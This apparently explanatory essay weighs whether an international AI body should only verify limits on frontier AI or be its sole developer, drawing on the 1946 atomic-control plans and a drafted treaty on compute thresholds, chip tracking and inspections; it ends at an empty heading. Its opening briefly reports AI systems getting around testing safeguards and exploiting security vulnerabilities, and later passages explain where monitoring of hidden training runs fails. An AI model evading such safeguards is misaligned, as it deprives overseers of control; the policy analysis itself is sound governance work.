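# Should an international AI body only verify limits, or be the sole developer of frontier AI?

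## What each mandate allows the body to do

Proponents use "international AI body" to mean an organisation that states would set up, usually by treaty, with authority over frontier AI systems, which are those at least as capable as any yet built. No such organisation exists yet, and proposals give it one of two main jobs. Under a verifier mandate, the body monitors and restricts what companies and governments build, but does not build frontier systems itself. Under a sole-developer mandate, only the body may build frontier systems.

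Governments have begun to discuss the first kind. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. They pointed to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited security vulnerabilities. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories want UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Neither the United States nor China signed. The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states in November to agree within a year on a framework for AI risks, backed by independent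 oversight. The idea that an international body should build the technology itself goes back to American plans for atomic energy in 1946.

### The acute risk period

The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could cause an irreversible catastrophe by building or misusing advanced AI, and nothing reliably prevents it. An early use of the term comes from a fundraising appeal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit (MIRI, 2017). MIRI argued that people would need a long, stable period to work out what a good long-run future looks like. It said the acute risk had to end first, because if catastrophe remained possible over the next few decades, people would have to make irreversible decisions under time pressure, and those would probably go very badly.

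In 2017, MIRI expected some project, rather than a treaty body, to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do roughly all the intellectual work people do. The project would deliberately limit this AGI and use it to develop a technology that would end the danger. It might be anything from a small startup to a multinational collaboration, but it would need a large enough lead over its rivals to have time for careful safety work. A follow-up post, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, explained that this was a guess at how a good outcome would most likely come about, and that MIRI was not itself trying to develop AGI.

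MIRI has since changed its answer, and now holds that an extinction-level catastrophe is extremely likely unless governments jointly suspend frontier research. In December 2025 it called for an end to the race to superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) and argued that this will take international coordination (MIRI, 2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper by MIRI researchers, drafts a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using current, safe systems. Within a decade, then, MIRI has held both of the main views on how the period ends, which are that a careful project builds the right thing first or that everybody stops. A sole developer roughly fits the first view, with states in charge of the project, and a verifier would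 help carry out the second. The essay *AI governance needs a theory of victory* describes the same two ideas in the early nuclear age, when people proposed both an international moratorium on development and a monopoly that one country would enforce alone.

The case for an international body rests partly on the limits of national regulation. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, argue that national rules may fail even at home, because people can use AI products from other countries and accidents and misuse can have effects across borders. States also hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, think the situation is more likely to resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer gains by cutting corners whatever the others do, than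 a mere coordination problem. In that case, norms alone will not hold, and somebody has to reward compliance and punish violations. Both mandates presume acute risk, but Ho and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction at all. Anyone who thinks the danger is small will find both mandates far out of proportion to it.

### Training, chips and thresholds

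To train a model, a developer feeds it very large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it, called model weights, until its outputs improve. Once training ends, the weights are the model, so anyone who copies them has the system. Inference means running a finished model to answer a question or carry out a task.

Training an AI system takes far more computing than using it once. Emery-Xu and colleagues estimate that the computing behind many frontier applications costs around $100 million and that a single use can cost as little as a few cents. Both figures are old, and an AI agent that works for hours costs much more than a few cents. But the imbalance matters for control, because many more people can run a system than can build one. A body that acts before or during training deals with a few large developers, while one that waits until afterwards may have to track down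 copies of the model file.

The usual measure of a training run is its FLOP, the number of floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps, that went into it. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, for 100 days (8.64 million seconds). The total is

10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A compute threshold is a total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) above which a developer must report a training run, get approval for it, or not do it at all. A developer could reach the same total with 5,000 chips in 200 days as with 10,000 of the same chips in 100 days, so a rule based only on cluster size would miss slow runs. A compute threshold is useful because a regulator can estimate a run's FLOP before the model exists, when nobody can yet test its capabilities.

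A compute threshold is a rough proxy for capability, and it becomes less accurate over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a $100 million system costs $10 million after two years and $1 million after four. Some of the fall comes from cheaper chips, which don't change the number of FLOP a training run uses. The rest comes from better algorithms, which let a developer match earlier frontier systems while staying under the threshold, so whoever sets the threshold will have to keep lowering it.

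Computing power, or "compute", also attracts regulators because chips are physical objects. The other two main inputs to AI are algorithms and data. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that these are easy to copy, share and steal. In the United States, a law against spreading software could also conflict with free-speech protections. Advanced chips have a very narrow supply chain, and a single company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced ones. An authority could in principle record each chip as it leaves the factory and track it to a data centre. Because chips differ in power, these records need a common unit. This is often the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

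However, counting chips does not show how they are being used, because the same hardware can train a new model or serve an old one to customers. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect that restricting access to chips that suffice for advanced AI will be difficult or impossible if ordinary business comes to depend on the same chips.

### Four powers

Four powers are enough to tell the two mandates apart:

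- to inspect: enter data centres, count chips, examine the records of training runs;
- to forbid: refuse or halt a particular run or release, after judging it against agreed limits;
- to build: train frontier systems with the body's own staff and chips;
- to exclude: keep everyone else from building frontier systems, however careful their plans.

A verifier holds the first two, though some proposals stop short of that. Under the "technology caps" that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, states enforce the caps themselves, perhaps with a third party that monitors compliance but has no authority to stop anything. Under what they call "International Verification", the body has that authority and could, for example, make a large training run impossible without its permission. The September 2026 appeal, in Stanciuc's account, includes standards and verification but no power to halt a run, so it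 is closer to technology caps.

A sole developer needs both of the last two powers, to build frontier AI and to exclude others from building it. Without the power to exclude, it would be one more laboratory competing with the others. A body that excluded others but built nothing itself would be administering a general halt, which a verifier with a strict enough threshold could also do.

Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss an "International Monopoly", a close relative of the sole-developer idea, in which a single organisation controls cutting-edge AI. They argue that it would need less intrusive monitoring than a cap, since nobody would have to supervise a state's training runs closely to tell the permitted ones from the forbidden ones. They concede, however, that if states create a monopoly on purpose, they might still have to track chips. They also allow for a version without a ban, in which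 members pool so many resources that rivals give up trying to catch up, making the organisation the sole developer in practice but not by law. They conclude that it is too soon to tell whether verification, monopoly or a non-proliferation club of leading powers is the most feasible.

### Panels, standards bodies and joint laboratories

People confuse several other proposed institutions with these two, partly because the early literature sorted proposals by function rather than by who would lose the right to build frontier AI. In July 2023, Ho and colleagues grouped eight functions into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish scientific consensus. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or acquire advanced systems and spread access to them, and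 an AI Safety Project would do safety research.

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" lists "develop frontier AI" and "control AI inputs" as functions, but it does not list excluding everyone else from development. It names the Atomic Development Authority, the central body in the 1946 plans, as a precedent for its proposed Collaborative, but the Collaborative might instead contract with existing companies for access to their models. Later, finer classifications put the enforcement of restrictions and joint international research into separate classes. Joint research is still a much broader class than exclusive development.

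The scientific panel is the easiest to distinguish from the other bodies because it can tell governments that a training run looks dangerous but cannot enter the data centre. Its model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose assessment at the time of the Ho and colleagues paper was written by 234 scientists from 66 states.

Standards bodies vary in how closely they check compliance, and the most intrusive come close to being verifiers. At the mild end, states report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The International Civil Aviation Organization goes further and checks whether countries adopt and enforce good safety rules, and states can close their airspace to flights from those that fail. Ho and colleagues put the detection and inspection of large data centres at the intrusive end. A standards body that does this has the first of a verifier's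 powers, and it becomes a full verifier once it can also refuse permission.

A joint laboratory pools money and talent from several countries and may well build AI, but it leaves everyone else free to do the same. Chatham House, a London policy institute, examined one such design for a laboratory devoted to safety research. It judged that the laboratory would be unlikely to control the most capable systems and would depend on commercial companies for information about them. A sole developer, if it worked, would control those systems itself and would not need companies to tell it about them.

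| Body | Inspect | Forbid | Build | Exclude others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sole developer | In dispute | In dispute | Yes | Yes |
| Scientific panel | No | No | No | No |
| Standards body | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Joint laboratory | No | No | Often | No |

### "CERN for AI" and "IAEA for AI"

Public debate mostly runs on two analogies, and neither settles which mandate the speaker has in mind.

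Governments founded CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, in 1954 to share equipment that none of them could afford alone, and it has never had an exclusive right to do particle physics. The phrase "CERN for AI" has several meanings. Chatham House uses it for its safety laboratory. In the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, it means a well-funded institution to build trustworthy AI, partly to repair Europe's weakness in technology. Other people mean a joint project, exclusive or not, to build frontier models. Under the proposal known as MAGIC, only a multinational consortium could build the most advanced AI. In 2023, Wright complained in *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping* that some of the proposals were vague and did not make clear whether they aimed at safety or at capabilities.

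"IAEA for AI" looks more definite because the International Atomic Energy Agency is famous for its inspectors, but the agency also issues safety standards and maintains a bank of nuclear fuel. Ho and colleagues cite that bank as a model for a body that holds and shares powerful technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues stress that the agency works differently for states with nuclear weapons, and that the great powers have never submitted to comparably invasive monitoring. An AI body that copied this arrangement would leave the leading AI powers largely alone, which is nearly the opposite of what most advocates of a verifier want. General comparisons with nuclear weapons are even less specific. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports one such comparison, but it doesn't show which mandate would follow, since nuclear history contains proposals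 for both.

### A company wants to train a larger model

Suppose the developer from the earlier calculation, whose run took 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, now wants to use 100,000 chips for 100 days. This would take ten times as much compute, or 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP.

If the body is only a verifier, a company applies to it for permission to train a model. Inspectors check the chips and the training plan, and the body may ask for safety tests before it decides. If it agrees, the company trains the model, keeps the weights and sells access. If it refuses, the company can still use the chips to serve older models, and inspectors have to keep checking that the chips are used for nothing else.

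If the body is the sole developer, the company's run is illegal whatever precautions it offers, and it cannot apply for permission. The body decides whether a model of that size should exist, and if it trains one, the company may become a customer. In the meantime, the company still has its 100,000 chips and customers who want the older models. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a monopoly to need lighter monitoring, but that depends on outsiders not having that kind of capacity. The company would therefore have to either give up most of its chips or accept inspections, as it would under a body that only verifies limits.

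## The same choice for atomic energy in 1946

In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. To prepare its position, the Secretary of State appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee gave the technical problem to five consultants: the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, three company executives, and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority. Their work was published as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work, but ended up unanimously rejecting it as the main safeguard.

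### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

Most people had in mind a scheme in which each country would keep its own atomic industry, promise not to build bombs and admit international inspectors.

A bomb needs either plutonium, which a reactor makes from uranium, or uranium-235, a rare form that a separation plant extracts from natural uranium. Both materials can also fuel a power station, and most of the work of producing them is the same for either use. An inspector in such a plant would therefore have to judge the owner's intentions.

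The consultants thought national rivalry would make that job hopeless. If a country is allowed to own a plant that is a few steps from a bomb, its neighbours will fear a surprise and so have a reason to start secret work of their own. Countries were also competing for uranium, which the consultants expected to cause a far more acute rivalry than oil had, and inspectors could do nothing about either pressure.

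Policing an industry that remained legal would also take many people. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single separation plant of the diffusion type. The inspectors would have to check employees as well as meters, question people of any rank, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Each inquiry would imply that the host country was cheating. The inspectors would be foreigners with legal immunities, looking into factories that had trade secrets to protect, and the consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone.

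The agency's inspectors also had to know at least as much as the people trying to evade them, because nobody can search intelligently for a type of factory they have never heard of. The consultants thought an agency that only policed would very soon fall behind the science, and that good scientists would not join it, because auditing and looking for bad faith offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". They compared the likely recruits to the squads that had enforced America's ban on alcohol.

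They still considered inspection vital. What they wanted was a system that left inspectors with much less to inspect.

### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants proposed taking all dangerous activities away from nations and giving them to an international body, the Atomic Development Authority. To make a bomb, a country has to obtain raw material, turn it into plutonium or uranium-235, and build a weapon from that. The consultants classed as dangerous any activity that carried out one of these steps, or could do so after small changes. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines, refineries, separation plants and large reactors. It alone would do research on atomic explosives.

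Governments and companies could do the rest under licence, including using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and, in time, operating power stations. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which nobody could use in a bomb without a major effort to purify it first. The consultants estimated that the Authority's own plants would produce about half of all atomic power and that the other half could be open to competition. The Authority would thus have held all four powers: to inspect, forbid, build and exclude.

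Ownership also changed what an inspector had to find. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation, whereas if countries may mine it for peaceful purposes, an inspector has to trace where the ore goes. The consultants called the opening of an unauthorised mine a "red light". A secret bomb programme would need a long chain of such steps, many of them hard to hide, so the consultants expected that only raw materials would need large-scale inspection. The Authority's engineers would see what was going on at licensed plants while helping to run them. If they suspected a site they had no right to enter, the Authority might take its evidence to an international court, which could ask the government to admit them.

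The Authority could not defend its plants by force against the host country, so it would spread plants and stockpiles among countries. If one government seized those on its soil, others would have similar ones on theirs. The consultants wanted early warning, and they estimated that a country that diverted fuel from a licensed power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of bombs.

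Denaturing was the plan's weak point because much of the "safe" category depended on it. A State Department press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), acknowledged that doubts about denaturing had arisen within two weeks of the plan's publication. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, state that it is not technically possible, although people believed at the time that it was. A sound version of the plan would therefore have left the Authority with more to own or inspect.

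### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to represent the United States on the Commission. Baruch kept the Authority and most of its powers. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he added a demand for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". The punishment would apply to any country that held a bomb or bomb material illegally, seized the Authority's property, obstructed its work or ran a dangerous project without a licence.

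According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants had relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. A violation would alert other nations, which would then decide how to respond. Baruch thought they would have too little time to do so. He warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

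Under the UN Charter, however, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto penalties. Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a violator. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the voting rules mattered little, and Zaidi and Dafoe agree. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, and the only real sanction would be the threat of war. Baruch had also exaggerated to the American public how much removing the veto mattered, which may have left him little room to compromise.

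The order of the steps probably mattered more. The consultants had left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Baruch said it would stop and dispose of its existing bombs only once the control system was working and penalties were in place. Zaidi and Dafoe read his plan as requiring a survey of Soviet resources first, after which the United States could have withdrawn having given up little. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made the same complaint at the time. He said the Soviet Union's only two bargaining cards were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that the plan required it to give up both before the United States decided whether to go ahead.

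### The Soviet reply and the deadlock

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay. According to a cable the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) sent home that evening, Gromyko also wanted two committees, one on exchanging scientific information and one to study policing and sanctions. Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico supported the American approach at the same meeting.

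On paper, the Soviet position then moved towards inspection. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, traces the change through Stalin's papers. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that the government appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where they would be subject to the veto. The Americans' text still called for international ownership. Baruch's version of 5 December, which Gromyko sent to Moscow (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946), still gave the Authority exclusive rights to weapons research and barred vetoes that would shield violators.

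At the end of December the Commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked them. By early 1947 the plan had no prospect of adoption, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history.

This is poor evidence that ownership is harder to negotiate than inspection, because it is doubtful that either government would have accepted a workable version of one or the other. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army and expected to stay ahead for years. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb the Soviet programme. No change of wording could have removed this obstacle, and both inspectors under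 a simple ban and the Authority's geologists would have faced it.

### How the IAEA got a smaller job

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, so there was no longer a single arsenal to hand over. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower made the more modest proposal that the nuclear powers give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would help other countries use it peacefully. The resulting International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. It promoted civilian nuclear technology and checked that countries did not use its help for military purposes. Governments kept their own nuclear plants and weapons.

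The IAEA's inspections became much broader after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons accept checks on all their nuclear material. The agency inspects, evaluates evidence and can refer a case to the Security Council (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*), but it still has no monopoly and no power to punish. This is close to the arrangement the consultants had rejected, in which nations control dangerous plants and international staff check them.

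Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Governments did agree only to partial enforcement, but the IAEA was easier to accept partly because it left existing arsenals alone. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, there were fewer than 20 nuclear bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959, two years after the agency opened.

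### Which arguments carry over to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and the objections to doing so. Critics point out that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapon, that software is hard to detect, that private companies do much of the work, and that experts disagree about the danger. Hatz replies that the comparison can still provide useful concepts and warnings about what fails, and can make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. These are good reasons to study 1946, but not to copy the Authority, because its design depended on particular facts about uranium and the politics of the time.

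The argument about technical knowledge applies well to AI. Inspectors who have never trained a frontier model may not recognise a new training method or a new way to hide a training run. But giving the verifier a strong research laboratory would largely solve this problem without a monopoly, so the argument does not by itself justify stopping everyone else from developing frontier AI. The consultants argued for exclusion separately, on the grounds of rivalry.

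Their prediction about recruits looks too pessimistic. Wasil notes that the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons have employed scientists from around the world to conduct rigorous inspections. But an AI inspectorate would have to compete with private laboratories for staff.

Rivalry may be even stronger with AI. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more stops being useful. But a sole international developer of AI would be harder to set up, because it would have to displace private companies, while in 1946 the American government already controlled the plants that the Authority was to take over.

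The "red light" depends most heavily on uranium. The consultants recognised this, writing that control would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Uranium had few commercial uses in 1946, so an unauthorised mine was suspicious in itself, whereas a large data centre is not, because ordinary businesses use the same chips. Better algorithms also make control harder, somewhat as the consultants feared clay would, because they reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

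Hatz reports two more limits on the comparison between chips and uranium, both from work by Sastry and colleagues. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and the release of a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Weights can also be copied, which undermines the 1946 protection against seizure. If the body ran its models in data centres in several countries, more governments could copy the weights. Hatz also cites Baker's more hopeful argument that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if it concentrates on hardware and researchers develop the methods in time.

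The American monopoly on the bomb made bargaining harder because every timetable favoured one side. Zaidi and Dafoe include equal military power among the conditions that might have made a deal possible. No country has a monopoly on advanced AI, so a treaty could start from a more equal position. But a body built around one country's companies and data centres would raise the Soviet objection again. Skobel'tsyn expected any international control organisation to be American in practice. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, conclude that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's lead.

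The negotiators of 1946 had also seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they still could not agree. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that governments may have to act on a later technology before they have seen the danger in a comparable disaster.

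## The case for a body that only monitors and restricts

People who want the body only to verify limits usually believe that nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely, and that an international laboratory wouldn't know either. So they want governments to stop the work everywhere and the body to check that it has stopped.

The most detailed plan of this kind is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI in November 2025, which has fifteen articles and a commentary on each. In the July 2026 conference version, they argue that the plan would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it today, though more capable AI or new training methods could weaken it.

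### Who would decide

The treaty would start with the United States and China, which lead in AI. They would form an Executive Council, which other countries might join later. The Council would set policy and the budget, and could act only by consensus.

The staff of a Coalition Technical Body under the Council would track chips, review training runs, decide which research is off limits and test new models. Either Council member could veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, its Director-General could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

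Other member countries would have little say. They could propose amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects where power lies, and they think an agreement with few decision-makers can adapt faster. They expect most countries to join anyway, partly because members could keep buying AI chips and outsiders mostly could not.

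### What developers could still train

The rules depend on how much computation a training run uses. They distinguish training a new model from post-training, which is further training of an existing model.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

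The Technical Body could make exceptions, for example for medical technology, self-driving cars or safety tests, subject to the Council's veto.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the maximum. The training run in the earlier example, at 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be 35 times the maximum. Scher and colleagues set the maximum below the level they expect to be dangerous, partly to leave a margin for improvements in algorithms. Governments have agreed to limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

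The separate limit on post-training deals with models already in circulation. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and released the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall the released weights, but they can try to stop anyone from improving them with large amounts of extra training.

The parties to the treaty would assume that anyone who exceeded the limits without permission was aiming for superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore only have to show that the run was too large. They would not have to judge intentions, a task that was one of the 1946 consultants' worries.

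### One training run from start to finish

Suppose France has joined the treaty and a company there wants to train a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. This would take about 12 days on 1,000 H100 chips running at half their rated speed.

Before the run starts, France has to send the Technical Body a report with all the training code, all the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Staff of the Technical Body read it under supervision, either on site or through a secure system, and the company can log what they look at. If the company withholds too much, the staff can refuse the run. They also agree in advance on small changes the company may make during the run.

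Inspectors representing the United States and China then visit the data centre. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, so that the company cannot introduce a new, more efficient technique unnoticed. Both countries' inspectors must approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors may not remove data or storage devices. The same rule applies within the United States and China, so a run of this size in California would need Chinese approval and one in Shanghai would need American approval.

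During training, the Technical Body can ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intermediate stages. If tests on one show, for example, an unexpected ability to break into computer systems, the Technical Body can order the company to pause training, and can pause all similar runs elsewhere, until it decides they are safe to continue. The draft sets no time limit on a pause, but each Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions, so either government could apparently cancel the order.

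If the run finishes, the company keeps the model. The Technical Body may test it to check whether the general limits are still low enough, but other governments get no access unless the owner agrees. If the company had spent the same 5 × 10²³ FLOP on improving a model from before the treaty, the run would have been illegal, because that is five times the limit for post-training.

The size limits are easy to apply, but deciding whether to pause requires judgement, so the Technical Body would need staff who can recognise a dangerous model. The 1946 worry that inspectors would fall behind the science is weaker under a halt, because the science would also slow down, provided governments can enforce the restrictions on research.

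### Tracking the chips

Limits on training would achieve little if developers could train models in secret. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, governments would have to find every cluster of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s and place it under monitoring. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. A secret cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the prohibited level. Owners would keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely. Large data centres could stay where they are.

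Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The 16-chip limit is therefore well below the size they are confident anyone can detect from outside, so the system would depend on sales records, police work and informants to find small clusters.

The Technical Body would track new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre. It would normally approve sales of chips between members. Sales of chip-making machines would need the Council's consent, because a country could otherwise join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

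At the monitored sites, owners would declare what their chips were doing, and the Technical Body could rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results matched. It could also use cameras and measure electricity use and network traffic. In 2025, training models needed much faster connections between chips than running them did, so slower cables could prevent a data centre from training large models while still letting it run models. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

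This arrangement assumes that existing models are safe to run. In an August 2025 paper, Scher and colleagues judged that they did not obviously seem capable of greatly speeding up the development of superintelligence. Models have improved a lot since then. If a permitted model can do useful AI research, inspectors have to check whether people are training new models and also what they use the permitted one for, which the paper describes as much harder. This difficulty is one reason MIRI wants governments to act early.

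### Restricting research

The most unusual part of the draft is a ban on some AI research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could use the permitted 10²⁴ FLOP to build a model that would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. Progress can also come in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold on its own.

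The restrictions would cover research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of training it across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. The Technical Body would allow some of this research under monitoring and ban the rest. Governments would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching banned research. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal.

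American and Chinese officials could check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. The paper puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, which is few enough to monitor. But millions of people have some technical knowledge of AI, and the paper concedes that a few researchers working on a different approach with ordinary computers would be hard to find. It calls restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and defends them only as necessary.

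### Inspections and withdrawal

A country that suspects another of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the Council agreed, the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Both the host and the accuser would have to accept the members of the team, and no country would have to admit more than 20 such inspections a year.

Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory, so in practice each would rely on its intelligence services to watch the other. Scher and colleagues expect this and design their proposal around it. The Technical Body would pass everything it learns to both governments, members would promise not to obstruct each other's satellites and other remote surveillance, and people who reported violations could claim asylum abroad. The power to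 block inspections resembles the Soviet veto in 1946, which mattered little, and it may matter little here too.

A country could leave the treaty after 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to hand over or disable all its monitored chips and its chipmaking equipment. The United States and China seem very unlikely to do this. Members could also take protective action, including military action as a last resort, against a country that tried to build superintelligence after leaving. The paper mentions stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, but leaves them out of the draft.

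### Why the body should not have a laboratory

The Technical Body would employ engineers to test models and develop better monitoring, but it would not train frontier systems. Scher and colleagues list a cautious, globally monitored joint project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban. Until then, there are several reasons to keep development and regulation separate.

Running its own laboratory would give the body interests of its own. It would compete for chips and staff with the companies it regulates, and it would gain whenever it tightened the limits on them. It would also have a reason to be lenient about its own risky training runs. The United States had a similar problem with its Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated it until Congress split the two jobs in 1974.

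Trade secrets would make the conflict worse. The draft requires developers to show their code and data to the Technical Body. A company might be willing to show them to inspectors who have no use for them, but would be unlikely to show them to a rival laboratory.

These objections are most convincing if the body builds AI and others are allowed to as well. A sole developer would have no lawful competitors at the frontier to hold back or copy. But it would still have to judge its own training runs, and if it judged them badly, no separate regulator could stop it unless states created one.

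A verifier would also have less power than a sole developer. Its officials could abuse their position to block useful research, leak secrets or harass scientists, but they would not control a superintelligence. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* offers some support for a narrow design, because it warns the UN against creating an overly broad AI agency without a specific mandate.

Scher and colleagues make a similar comparison in answering the charge that their treaty would help authoritarian governments. They admit that officials could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but they think the present course is more dangerous because it could leave superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people. Even so, their verifier is narrow only compared with a monopoly. It would limit what scientists may study and teach, and let two governments veto other countries'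 training runs.

Verifiers also have more precedents than sole developers. The nearest precedent for a sole developer is the Atomic Development Authority, which governments never created. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities and has over 1,400 surveillance cameras. START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union to cut long-range nuclear forces, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

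Scher and colleagues caution that such cases show that governments can agree to intrusive checks, but not that the checks would work for AI. In a talk about the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said that AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful, which makes it hard to separate a safe civilian version from a dangerous one.

A verifier also fits the growing support for "red lines", meaning limits that no developer may cross. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for internationally agreed red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Governments can agree on such limits even if they disagree about what anyone should eventually build, and inspectors can check compliance without the governments needing a laboratory.

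Some supporters of red lines regard a "CERN for AI" as a distraction. They argue that if companies remained free to race, a public laboratory would just be another competitor, and probably a slow one. To replace the companies with it, governments would have to merge firms that would all resist, which looks harder than setting up an inspectorate. These supporters would rather see governments agree on limits first and settle the technical details later, as they did to protect the ozone layer. This argument assumes that the world mainly lacks enforcement. Someone who thinks the main shortage is safety research on the most capable models has more reason to want a laboratory.

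### What the existing inspectorates could not do

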